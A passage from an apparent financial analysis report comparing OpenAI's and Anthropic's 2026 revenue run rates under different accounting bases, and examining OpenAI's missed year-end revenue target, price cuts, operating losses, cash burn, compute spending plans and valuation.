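| Third quarter | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion | $15.7 billion |

The last column is this report's own calculation, explained below.

Anthropic's run rates are consistent with these accounts. Its second-quarter revenue corresponds to an average run rate of about $46 billion. The run rate was about $30 billion at the start of the quarter, so if it rose evenly, it reached about $62 billion by the end of June. An even rise from there to $71 billion would produce $16.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, 2% less than Anthropic recorded (own calculations).

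In the third quarter, Anthropic's recorded revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's, while its run rate at the end of September was 42% higher. The recorded lead is larger because the accounts cover all three months, and OpenAI was much smaller in July than in September. Anthropic grew more slowly within the quarter, so its average was closer to its final level. The 70% figure is better for comparing sales over the summer, and the 42% figure better describes where the companies stood in early October.

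Anthropic's figures are better documented than OpenAI's. Anthropic's interim accounts are unaudited, but they are part of an SEC filing, and a company can be liable to investors for false statements in one. Most of OpenAI's figures come from leaks, a call with investors and an interview. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the FT verified his reporting.

No quarter has ended since those accounts. Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on 19 November, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Its first results as a listed company, for the fourth quarter, should follow in early 2027.

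### Taking the partners' cut out of Anthropic's figure

Putting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis requires knowing what share of it comes through partners and what share of those sales the partners keep.

Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Wallstreetcn article based on Reuters's reporting. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution that year, which is 16 cents per dollar of partner sales but less than 8 cents per dollar of total revenue.

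With the shares rounded to half and 16%, the partners' cut is 8% of Anthropic's revenue. On a net basis, July's $65 billion becomes about $60 billion and September's $71 billion about $65 billion (own calculations).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts partner sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, almost the same share as in 2025, although it had grown from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. It is less certain that the partners' cut has stayed the same. Larger volumes may have let Anthropic negotiate it down, and its newer arrangement with Microsoft may have different terms.

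The table shows Anthropic's net run rate for late September under different assumptions (own calculations).

| Share of revenue through partners | Partners keep 10% | Partners keep 16% | Partners keep 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, as in 2024 | $68.7 billion | $67.4 billion | $65.3 billion |
| 48%, as in early 2026 | $67.6 billion | $65.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 70% | $66.0 billion | $63.0 billion | $58.6 billion |
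| 100% | $63.9 billion | $59.6 billion | $53.3 billion |

Every result for Anthropic is above OpenAI's $50 billion. If 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through partners, they would have to keep 62% of each sale to bring Anthropic down to that level. If they keep 16%, Anthropic would remain above $50 billion even if all its revenue came through partners.

Anthropic would be slightly ahead of OpenAI even by Dresser's estimate that gross counting accounted for $8 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate in April. Removing the same proportion from Anthropic's September figure leaves about $52 billion (own calculation).

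A stricter net comparison would also subtract what OpenAI pays Microsoft, reportedly 20% of revenue up to a cap. If the $50 billion includes that money, OpenAI keeps about $40 billion, which widens Anthropic's lead. The comparison would also subtract app-store fees at both companies, which would probably lower OpenAI's figure more because it sells more to consumers.

### Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full

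Outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's revenue on a gross basis, because neither OpenAI nor its partners disclose the partners' sales of its models. Anthropic's prospectus gives the share of its revenue that comes through partners, and Reuters could estimate the partners' cut from it. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential.

The result also depends on what counts as gross revenue. Anthropic's method, applied strictly, would add less than $5 billion to OpenAI's figure. Including all Azure sales as well would bring the September total to about $62 billion if those sales stayed at their estimated 2024 proportion, or to $70 billion if they were $20 billion.

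The adjustment can therefore be small for Anthropic and large for OpenAI even if their partners sell the same amount. Suppose partners sell $20 billion a year of each company's models. Anthropic already counts all $20 billion, so switching to net counting removes only the partners' 16%, or $3.2 billion. If the partner sales of OpenAI's models are all on Azure, OpenAI counts none of them, so including them adds the full $20 billion.

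For this reason, it is safer to convert Anthropic's revenue to a net basis than OpenAI's to a gross one. Converting Anthropic's revenue means subtracting a modest commission that can be estimated from the accounts, while converting OpenAI's means adding sales that may be as large as two-fifths of its revenue or far smaller.

### How the lead changed hands in 2026

OpenAI began the year with more than twice Anthropic's run rate, and by the end of June the ratio had reversed. Anthropic announced several of its figures during that period, and Willison collected them. The April estimate for OpenAI comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*.

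| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $20 billion | About $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | About $25 billion | More than $30 billion |
| End of June | About $28 billion (own calculation) | About $62 billion (own calculation) |
| End of September | About $50 billion | About $71 billion |
| End of October | About $50 billion | About $81 billion |

When Anthropic took the lead depends on how its revenue is counted. In early April, its $30 billion would have been about $28 billion on a net basis, more than the estimate for OpenAI, but $22 billion with Dresser's correction, which is less than that estimate. By May, Anthropic led by either count. It had passed $47 billion, or about $34 billion with the same proportional correction, while OpenAI was still below $30 billion (own calculations).

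On recorded revenue, too, Anthropic first passed OpenAI in the second quarter, according to KSL. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the previous quarter, Nolan reports, while OpenAI's grew 18% (own calculation).

Recorded revenue grew at almost the same pace at both companies in the third quarter, 47% at Anthropic and nearly 50% at OpenAI, so Anthropic's lead stayed at about 70%. But OpenAI was catching up fast by run rate. Anthropic's run rate was about 2.2 times OpenAI's at the end of June and only 1.4 times at the end of September (own calculations). This change doesn't show up in quarterly averages because Anthropic's lead was growing for most of the second quarter and shrinking for much of the third.

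Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth over the summer to users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive Astra model. He expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. In October, Anthropic added about $10 billion to its run rate while OpenAI's barely moved, which supports his forecast. But one month is weak evidence of a trend, especially since momentum had already shifted once during the summer.

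### Who pays each company

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Morningstar puts their share of its revenue at roughly 80%, and *Meet the Father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital, puts it at about 85%. InterCapital describes OpenAI's mix as the inverse, dominated by consumers. That description was out of date by the autumn, when Friar said OpenAI's revenue was split evenly between businesses and consumers.

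Applied to the September run rates, these shares give the following estimates (own calculations).

| Customers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | About $25 billion | $57 billion to $60 billion |
| Consumers | About $25 billion | $11 billion to $14 billion |

Anthropic's shares of business and consumer revenue date from earlier in the year, and the two companies may define those categories differently. A freelance programmer with a personal subscription, for example, could be counted in either. But the differences are large, with Anthropic earning more than twice as much as OpenAI from businesses and OpenAI earning about twice as much as Anthropic from consumers.

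However, OpenAI was gaining ground with businesses. Its enterprise run rate grew 107% in the third quarter, from about $12 billion to $25 billion. Anthropic's grew by only about $7 billion, assuming businesses accounted for 80% of its total run rate throughout the quarter (own calculations).

The revenue mix also affects how reliable the revenue is. In 2025 about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from usage-based fees and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic expects usage-based fees to remain the great majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future. According to 龙, citing the same draft, most of its large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

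Relatively few customers account for most of the revenue. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average was $2.2 million per large customer and about $230 per small one (own calculations).

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, so the company was becoming less dependent on them. Two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, but none exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

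Existing customers drove much of Anthropic's growth. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure normally compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so these customers were spending about nine times as much. The increase shows how useful they found the models, but it also means that Anthropic's run rate depends heavily on spending that companies had only recently begun.

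OpenAI has published no comparable figures. Its many consumer subscriptions may make its revenue steadier from month to month, because no single subscriber accounts for much of it and people often keep paying for a service they seldom use. But most consumers can cancel within a month, and without figures on how many do, it isn't possible to tell which company's run rate is the more reliable guide to next year's revenue.

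### Which results depend on the method

The table compares the two companies at the end of September on five bases (own calculations, except for the companies' own figures).

| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own run rate | $50 billion | $71 billion | 42% |
| Both without the partners' cut | $50 billion | $65.5 billion | 31% |
| Both by Anthropic's accounting method | $50 billion to $55 billion | $71 billion | 29% to 42% |
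| Customer spending, with Azure at its 2024 proportion | $62.5 billion | $71 billion | 14% |
| Customer spending, with $20 billion on Azure | $70 billion | $71 billion | 1% |

Anthropic's lead in revenue is secure, because the first three rows make it very unlikely that OpenAI is ahead. Its lead in customer spending is likely but less certain. OpenAI would be ahead there only if its partners were making more than $21 billion a year in sales that OpenAI doesn't count, and the older data suggest much less.

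OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level only if the $70 billion was an accurate total of customer spending, and even then OpenAI was collecting far less of the money. Readers of the September reports, however, would reasonably have thought that the two companies were almost level.

OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic among businesses, however partner sales are counted. Cloud partners sell to businesses, so adjusting for them doesn't change OpenAI's consumer lead. Subtracting the partners' entire cut would leave Anthropic with about $51 billion from businesses, still twice OpenAI's $25 billion. Adding $20 billion of Azure sales would bring OpenAI to $45 billion, compared with at least $57 billion for Anthropic on the same basis (own calculations).

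The growth comparison depends much more on whether it uses recorded revenue or run rates, and neither measure of growth over the summer predicted what happened in October. By the end of October, OpenAI would have needed $31 billion of uncounted partner sales to match Anthropic, about one and a half times the disputed $20 billion.

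## Judging the target of $70 billion by year-end

On 9 October, the day after the FT's report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of December. OpenAI had shared this forecast with investors in talks over its latest funding round, according to Dina, and people familiar with the matter said growth in sales to businesses accounted for most of it.

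The year-end forecast is separate from the "almost $70 billion" that Mills had reported for September, though the two are easy to confuse. The forecast is further evidence against the September figure, because a company already near $70 billion would be unlikely to try to win over investors by predicting $70 billion three months later. *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the people who described the forecast also put the run rate at the end of September at about $50 billion.

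It is less clear whether the $70 billion target counts cloud partners' sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the target's accounting basis is unspecified and estimates that if it includes those sales, OpenAI's own run rate would end the year in the low to mid $60 billions. But the target and the $50 billion figure came from the same people, so they are probably on the same basis, and the calculations below assume they are.

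### The growth the target required

Going from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months requires 40% growth, or about 12% a month. At that monthly rate, the run rate would reach $55.9 billion at the end of October and $62.6 billion at the end of November (own calculations).

| Period | Growth in the run rate | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to August 2025 | 3.2 times a year | 10% |
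| First half of 2026 | About 40% in six months | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 77% in three months | 21% |
| Needed for the target | 40% in three months | 12% |

The monthly averages are this report's own calculations. The first row uses Epoch AI's growth rate. The second assumes that the run rate rose from $20 billion to $28.2 billion, the end-of-June figure implied by the 77% growth shown in OpenAI's presentation.

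The target required OpenAI to grow by 40% in three months. That looks ambitious compared with the first half of the year, when the same growth took six months, but cautious compared with the third quarter, because it allowed growth to slow by almost half. It meant adding $20 billion to the run rate, nearly as much as the roughly $22 billion OpenAI had added in its best quarter. How realistic the target was in October depended on whether the third quarter was the start of a faster trend or a single jump after a successful product launch.

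Most of the growth had to come from businesses. If businesses and consumers each made up $25 billion of the run rate in September, and the consumer part grew by 20%, as consumer revenue had in the third quarter, the business part had to grow by 60% in three months, to $40 billion (own calculation).

### Two months without growth

On 3 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Forlini, citing the report, says this was about 20% below internal expectations. The Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), says it was almost a fifth below the company's internal fourth-quarter forecast.

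The internal forecast was probably for the end of November, although neither account gives the date it applied to. A run rate of $50 billion is 20% below $62.5 billion, which is almost exactly what OpenAI would have reached by the end of November on an even path to $70 billion. It is 29% below the $70 billion planned for the end of December, and 16% below the average run rate on the same path over the whole quarter (own calculations).

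If so, OpenAI gave investors the same figure it expected internally. Companies often give outsiders a lower target than their internal one, so that they can fall a little short of their own plans without disappointing anyone, but OpenAI seems to have left itself no such margin. If the internal forecast for the end of December was instead $62.5 billion, OpenAI either gave investors a figure 12% above its own forecast or lowered the forecast after October.

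The run rate could have grown between the two dates and still been "about $50 billion" at both. For example, a rise from $48 billion in September to $52 billion in November would be growth of 4% a month (own calculation), a third of what the target required.

### The reasons given for the stall

According to the Journal, sales surged after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, but its successor, GPT-6.2, had a weaker reception, and customers spent less than OpenAI had expected. Reports that relay this explanation differ on how much they blame GPT-6.2. Forlini writes that its reception was at least partly responsible, while the Guardian says "mostly". Landymore also mentions the model but adds that insiders attributed the flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending.

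Opinions of GPT-6.2 were mixed. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for coding instead, but was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so a disappointing model could explain why growth didn't resume that month, but not why it stopped in October. Sales had been weak since the end of September, and by the end of October the run rate should already have been almost $6 billion higher.

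Competition from Anthropic fits the dates better. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just before the stall, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Woolf considers Opus 5.5 better than Anthropic's larger Fable 5.1 model and estimates that it costs customers 40% to 60% less than the previous Opus. Anthropic's run rate grew by about $10 billion in October.

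Business customers can switch quickly. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending management company Ramp, as saying that "billions of dollars of business spend" can move between providers within a month when a new model comes out. OpenAI may have gained customers this way in August and September, when Anthropic grew slowly, and may have lost some of them in October. FutureSearch puts Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on direct access to models at 55%, against 31% for OpenAI, but a share at one date doesn't show which company was gaining.

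Forlini also names two newer competitors, Google's Neon, released in late November, and Amazon's Ergo, released in early December. Neither can have had much effect on OpenAI's sales in October and November, so they matter more for December.

### How price cuts could hold revenue down

OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply just before the stall. Developers pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Text the model reads (input) costs less than text it writes (output), and text it has already read in the same task (cached input) costs least. The table gives OpenAI's prices per million tokens, as Woolf lists them.

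| Model | Date in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced price | 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol at its August price to GPT-6.1 Sol paid 50% to 75% less for the same number of tokens. The customer had to use two to four times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn as much as before (own calculations).

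GPT-6.1 Sol probably also drew customers away from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model. Woolf found that the two performed comparably, but Astra had launched less than four weeks earlier at five times the input and output price and ten times the cached price. For every $10 billion of run rate that moved from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI would lose $8 billion to $9 billion unless those customers increased their usage (own calculation). This shift could explain why growth stopped so soon after the September surge. However, it is an inference from the price list, and OpenAI has not published revenue by model.

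If the $50 billion run rate is based on September's use, it mostly reflects the older, higher prices, because GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale for only the last two days of that month. So OpenAI's revenue from the same customers could fall in October even if they used its models more.

These cuts affected pay-by-use customers more than subscribers. VeitB (2026) announced the August cut on OpenAI's developer forum, in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, and said that usage under Pro, Plus and Business subscriptions would not change.

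OpenAI attributed its September price cuts to improvements in running its models, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), so each sale may have remained profitable. It was also under pressure from cheaper rivals. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reported that cost-conscious customers were turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. By then, prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

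Evidence is mixed on whether customers spend more when prices fall. Phillips reports that Ramp's price index, based on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% from its February peak by late October. Ramp's customers kept using more tokens, but their spending was flat in August and September, which Kharazian says had not happened before. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which gives developers access to many AI models, showing that total spending rose even though the price per token fell by more than half from April.

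Ramp's customers can't be typical of the whole market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from about $95 billion to $121 billion in the same two months (own calculation), which is hard to reconcile with flat business spending. Still, the Ramp data show that use can rise while revenue stays flat, and from outside the company, much the same appears to have happened at OpenAI in October and November.

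The price cuts and Opus 5.5 together explain October better than GPT-6.2 does, and GPT-6.2 probably made November worse. However, Bloomberg reported the target ten days after the last of these cuts, so OpenAI had presumably allowed for them. It more likely overestimated how much extra use lower prices would bring, or how many customers it would keep.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal that the company had only just begun to tap AI's economic potential. The spokesperson also said that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw significant new commercial opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI sells its cybersecurity products under a program called Daybreak. The company also told Fortune that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that its business was becoming more diversified.

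None of this contradicts the Journal's figures. The enterprise run rate doubled before the stall, and the target depended on that growth continuing. Advertising was growing fast, but from a low base. Its run rate was about $2 billion before the holiday shopping season, and would have had to be about seven times as large to close the $12.6 billion gap between OpenAI and the path to its target at the end of November (own calculation). OpenAI gave no revenue figure for its cybersecurity products.

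If advertising added about $1 billion to the run rate between late August and late November while the total stayed flat from September, OpenAI's other sales may have shrunk slightly. However, the rounding in "about $50 billion" could easily hide a change of that size.

### What December would have to deliver

To reach $70 billion by the end of the year, OpenAI's run rate would have to grow by 40%, or $20 billion, in December alone. It rose by $22 billion in the entire third quarter. Even if December matched that quarter's average monthly growth of 21%, the run rate would end the year at about $60 billion. At the 12% a month that the target originally required, it would reach $70 billion at the end of February (own calculations).

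The target could be even harder to reach depending on how OpenAI calculates the run rate. If it multiplies all of December's revenue by twelve, low sales early in the month would reduce the result, and daily sales would have to be about 90% higher by 31 December than at the start of the month. If it annualizes only the last day's revenue, a 40% increase would be enough (own calculations, assuming steady growth through the month). Many offices also close in late December, which reduces paid use.

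The chance of reaching the target on time therefore seems to be a few percent at most. If a figure of $70 billion appears in January, it would be worth checking first whether it includes partner sales, because adding customers' spending on Microsoft's Azure could raise the $50 billion figure to between $62 billion and $70 billion without any growth.

Outsiders were slow to see the shortfall. In a forecast that cites OpenAI's third-quarter results, FutureSearch still assumed that the run rate would end the year between $63 billion and $68 billion. It gave OpenAI only a 10% chance of being below $64 billion in June 2027. OpenAI's run rate would have to grow by 3.6% a month to get from $50 billion at the end of November to $64 billion in June (own calculation).

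### OpenAI's record and forecasts made while raising money

A forecast given in funding talks is part of a sales pitch. Rao described the target as an attempt to reassure investors, and it made the $1.4 trillion valuation under discussion easier to defend. Investors also couldn't check the forecast when they heard it, whereas they could check a run rate for a month that had already ended.

OpenAI had reason to be optimistic, but also reason not to promise something it thought impossible. Missing the target within three months would put it in a weak position if it were still raising money. Its internal forecast also appears to have matched the target.

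OpenAI had met its main revenue targets for 2025. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company expected to end the year with a run rate above $20 billion (Bort, 2025), and it did (Fortune, 2026). Fortune (2025) also described documents that month in which OpenAI expected $13 billion of sales for the year. Its audited revenue was $13.1 billion.

These were easier targets than the one for 2026. Both reports appeared with less than two months of the year left, and the trend Epoch AI had measured already pointed to a run rate above $20 billion. The targets show that OpenAI could forecast well when growth continued as before, but not that it could predict how customers would respond to a new model or a large price cut.

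OpenAI's 2026 revenue forecast seems to have been too high as well. In September it expected about $40 billion for the year. It recorded $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, so it would have needed $17.6 billion in the fourth, which is an average run rate of about $70 billion throughout the quarter. If the run rate had risen steadily to the year-end target of $70 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would have been only about $14.9 billion (own calculations). Either the $40 billion included more kinds of sales, or OpenAI was even more optimistic in September than in October.

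In December, EconoTimes reported a much lower projection of about $35 billion, which is consistent with the run rate staying at about $50 billion until the end of the year. If that projection is recent, OpenAI no longer expects to meet the target.

An investor who receives a forecast like this can ask for its assumptions, especially about prices and growth in use, and for the run rate in each month since. By early November, October's figure alone would have shown that OpenAI was behind. Anyone who invested after that without asking for the figure was relying on a forecast that OpenAI could already compare with its actual sales.

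OpenAI's longer-term forecasts depend on growth resuming. In February, Fortune reported that the company projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. To reach that from about $35 billion in 2026, revenue would have to grow eightfold in four years, or about 68% a year. That is slower than in 2026, when revenue was on course to reach about 2.7 times its 2025 level, but it still requires average growth of more than 4% a month (own calculations).

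## Weighing the revenue against losses, commitments and valuation

A run rate leaves out costs, so readers need to compare it with what OpenAI spends, what it plans to spend and what investors are paying for its shares. Whether the September figure was $50 billion or $70 billion hardly matters for the comparison with spending, because customers had paid the extra $20 billion, if it existed, to cloud partners, and OpenAI couldn't use it to pay its own bills.

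### The third-quarter loss

OpenAI's operating loss, the amount by which its operating costs exceeded its revenue, was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to FT reporting summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

Other reports gave an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, which leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in company shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but it reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company. The loss that includes this pay is therefore the better measure of what the quarter cost OpenAI's owners.

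Either loss is best compared with the $10 billion of revenue recorded in the same three months. Including share-based pay, OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue (own calculation). The adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

That improvement is smaller than it looks. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of additional costs (own calculation). Some of those costs were probably for developing future models and would have arisen anyway. But revenue growth doesn't bring a company closer to profit if its costs rise by more.

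If costs stayed at their third-quarter level, OpenAI would break even at a run rate of about $94 billion, or $84 billion excluding share-based pay (own calculations). Costs will probably rise, because OpenAI plans to buy far more computing capacity.

### Losses and cash outflow

A company's loss can differ from the amount of cash it uses. Share-based pay adds to the loss without using cash, and a company that pays for a data center this year records the cost gradually over the years it uses the building. Investors who want to know when a company will run out of money look at free cash flow, the cash its business brings in minus what it spends on running the business and on buildings and equipment. People often call negative free cash flow "cash burn".

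A company's loss and its cash burn can differ widely. OpenAI's expenses exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, according to Oninvest's summary of the audited accounts, but it burned $8.5 billion in cash that year (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*).

The widely quoted figure of about $280 billion to 2030 is a cash outflow, although 鲍 calls it a cumulative loss. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), it comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal and that the FT later obtained. In it, OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030, compared with the roughly $305 billion it had projected in May for the same years.

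| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $13.5 billion | Operating loss, including share-based pay | Third quarter of 2026 |
| $10.9 billion | Operating loss without share-based pay | Third quarter of 2026 |
| $278 billion | Projected negative free cash flow | 2026 to 2030 |
| About $750 billion | Projected spending on computing | To 2030 |
| About $856 billion | Projected spending on computing and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |

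Adding the $278 billion to the spending on computing would count some of the same money twice. The cash outflow already includes whatever OpenAI itself pays for computing, and the $278 billion is the part of that outflow that remains to be financed after customers' payments.

### How long the cash could last

OpenAI's reported cash of more than $130 billion is harder to confirm because the company has not published a balance sheet for 2026. The figure is suspiciously close to what OpenAI raised during the year: $122 billion in the March round and $11 billion that had arrived by early November, or $133 billion in total (own calculation).

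OpenAI may not have received all of the $122 billion it raised. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the sum as investor commitments, which investors may pay in installments. The Information reported that OpenAI was also on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to a headline on Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article.

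If OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026, its projection implies that it will burn another $233 billion over the following four years, or about $58 billion a year. At that rate, cash of $130 billion at the end of 2026 would last a little over two years. If the $130 billion is instead the amount raised during 2026, about $88 billion of it would be left at the end of the year, in addition to any cash OpenAI already had in January. The $88 billion alone would last about a year and a half (own calculations).

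OpenAI isn't about to run out of money, but by its own projections it will need at least another $100 billion from investors or lenders before the end of the decade.

### What the $750 billion includes

The $750 billion is a projection, though it is often treated as a debt. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes it as the amount OpenAI expected in July to spend on computing by 2030. *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026) attributes the figure to one person familiar with the matter. Neither article gives the amount covered by signed contracts.

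The higher figure, $856 billion, comes from the same July presentation as the $278 billion. Stan cautions that the higher figure covers infrastructure as well as computing, so it may not be comparable with the $600 billion target OpenAI gave in February. The same caution applies to the $750 billion.

Comparisons with Anthropic can also mix plans with contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, compares OpenAI's $750 billion with $517 billion of computing deals at Anthropic. A company's plans normally exceed its signed contracts, so the difference may be a poor guide to which company has taken on larger commitments.

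Outside companies are also financing much of the construction. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, agreed in August to back the first phase of a data center project in Ohio with as much as $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Stan cites such financing to explain how OpenAI's projected cash outflow could fall while its projected spending rose. The financing reduces what OpenAI pays up front, but the partners will expect to earn their money back, presumably from what OpenAI pays to use the capacity.

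### How fast revenue would have to grow

Spread over five years, $750 billion is $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's run rate. If revenue came to $35 billion in 2026 and then stayed at $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $235 billion from 2026 through 2030, less than a third of the $750 billion (own calculations).

The table shows the growth OpenAI would need instead. It starts from revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and assumes the same percentage growth every year (own calculations). In three of the four cases, 70% of revenue is assumed to be available for computing, and the rest pays for staff, marketing and everything else.

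| Assumptions | Total revenue needed | Growth per year | Revenue in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue goes to computing, by 2030 | $750 billion | 77% | $347 billion |
| 70% goes to computing, by 2030 | $1,071 billion | 99% | $551 billion |
| 70% goes to computing, by 2030, and investors or lenders add $278 billion | $674 billion | 71% | $301 billion |
| 70% goes to computing, spread to 2032 | $1,071 billion | 48% | $372 billion |

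The 70% is generous by current standards, since OpenAI's costs are more than twice its revenue, but it is roughly what OpenAI's own projections imply. The company has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, and the July presentation projects $350 billion in 2030. With steady growth between those years, revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total about $880 billion. Adding the $278 billion outflow and subtracting $856 billion for computing and infrastructure leaves about $300 billion, or 34% of revenue, for other costs (own calculations, assuming OpenAI pays the whole $856 billion itself).

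OpenAI's plan is consistent in theory. If outsiders cover the shortfall, revenue has to grow by about 70% a year, much slower than in 2026. Without outside money, revenue would have to double every year until 2030.

The hardest test is whether OpenAI can take in $105 billion in 2027. If it ends 2026 at a run rate of $50 billion, it would have to grow by about 12% every month of 2027 to do so (own calculation). Its 2026 year-end target required the same pace for three months, and OpenAI hardly grew in the first two.

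Timing makes the largest difference in the table. Spreading the same spending over two more years cuts the required growth from 99% to 48% a year, so it matters a great deal how much of the plan OpenAI can postpone.

### What OpenAI can delay or cancel

Most of the contracts are confidential, but the deals announced so far differ in how firmly they bind OpenAI.

Letters of intent are the easiest commitments to abandon. Nvidia had signed one to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but in early 2026 this became a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Although the supplier reduced its commitment in this case, the example shows that an announced total can be much larger than the final deal.

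Agreements for "up to" a certain capacity are probably flexible in their later phases. OpenAI's agreement in Ohio covers up to about 8 gigawatts, but Deccan Chronicle reports that only the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of that, should come online by 2028. Customers usually start paying for such capacity when they can use it, so most of the bill would come due late in the decade or afterward. Construction delays would postpone payment further but also leave OpenAI with less capacity to sell.

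Contracts for capacity that a supplier has already built or ordered are the hardest to escape, because the supplier has spent money relying on OpenAI's promise. Projects that OpenAI builds itself are just as hard to escape, because it can't hand back a half-finished building. 东方财富网 reports that OpenAI has promised to put $20 billion into a data center in Georgia as part of a plan to gain more control over its computing. Owning a data center may be cheaper in the long run.

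OpenAI also chose to raise its projections from $600 billion in February to $750 billion in July, so some of the increase was probably not yet under contract and could be dropped. But OpenAI sells computing capacity and uses it to develop new models, so postponing new capacity may slow the company's growth.

### What investors were asked to pay

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). By the end of March, the round had grown to $122 billion. The reported valuation of $852 billion includes the new investment, since it equals $730 billion plus $122 billion (own calculation).

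About two-thirds of the $122 billion came from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell computing to OpenAI. Part of their investment returns to them as sales, so it is weaker evidence of the company's value than the same sum from an investor that sells nothing to OpenAI.

In September, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in late October, and about a week later it cut the amount to no more than $20 billion.

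| Date | Amount | Valuation | Divided by a $50 billion run rate | Divided by $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $122 billion raised | $852 billion | – | – |
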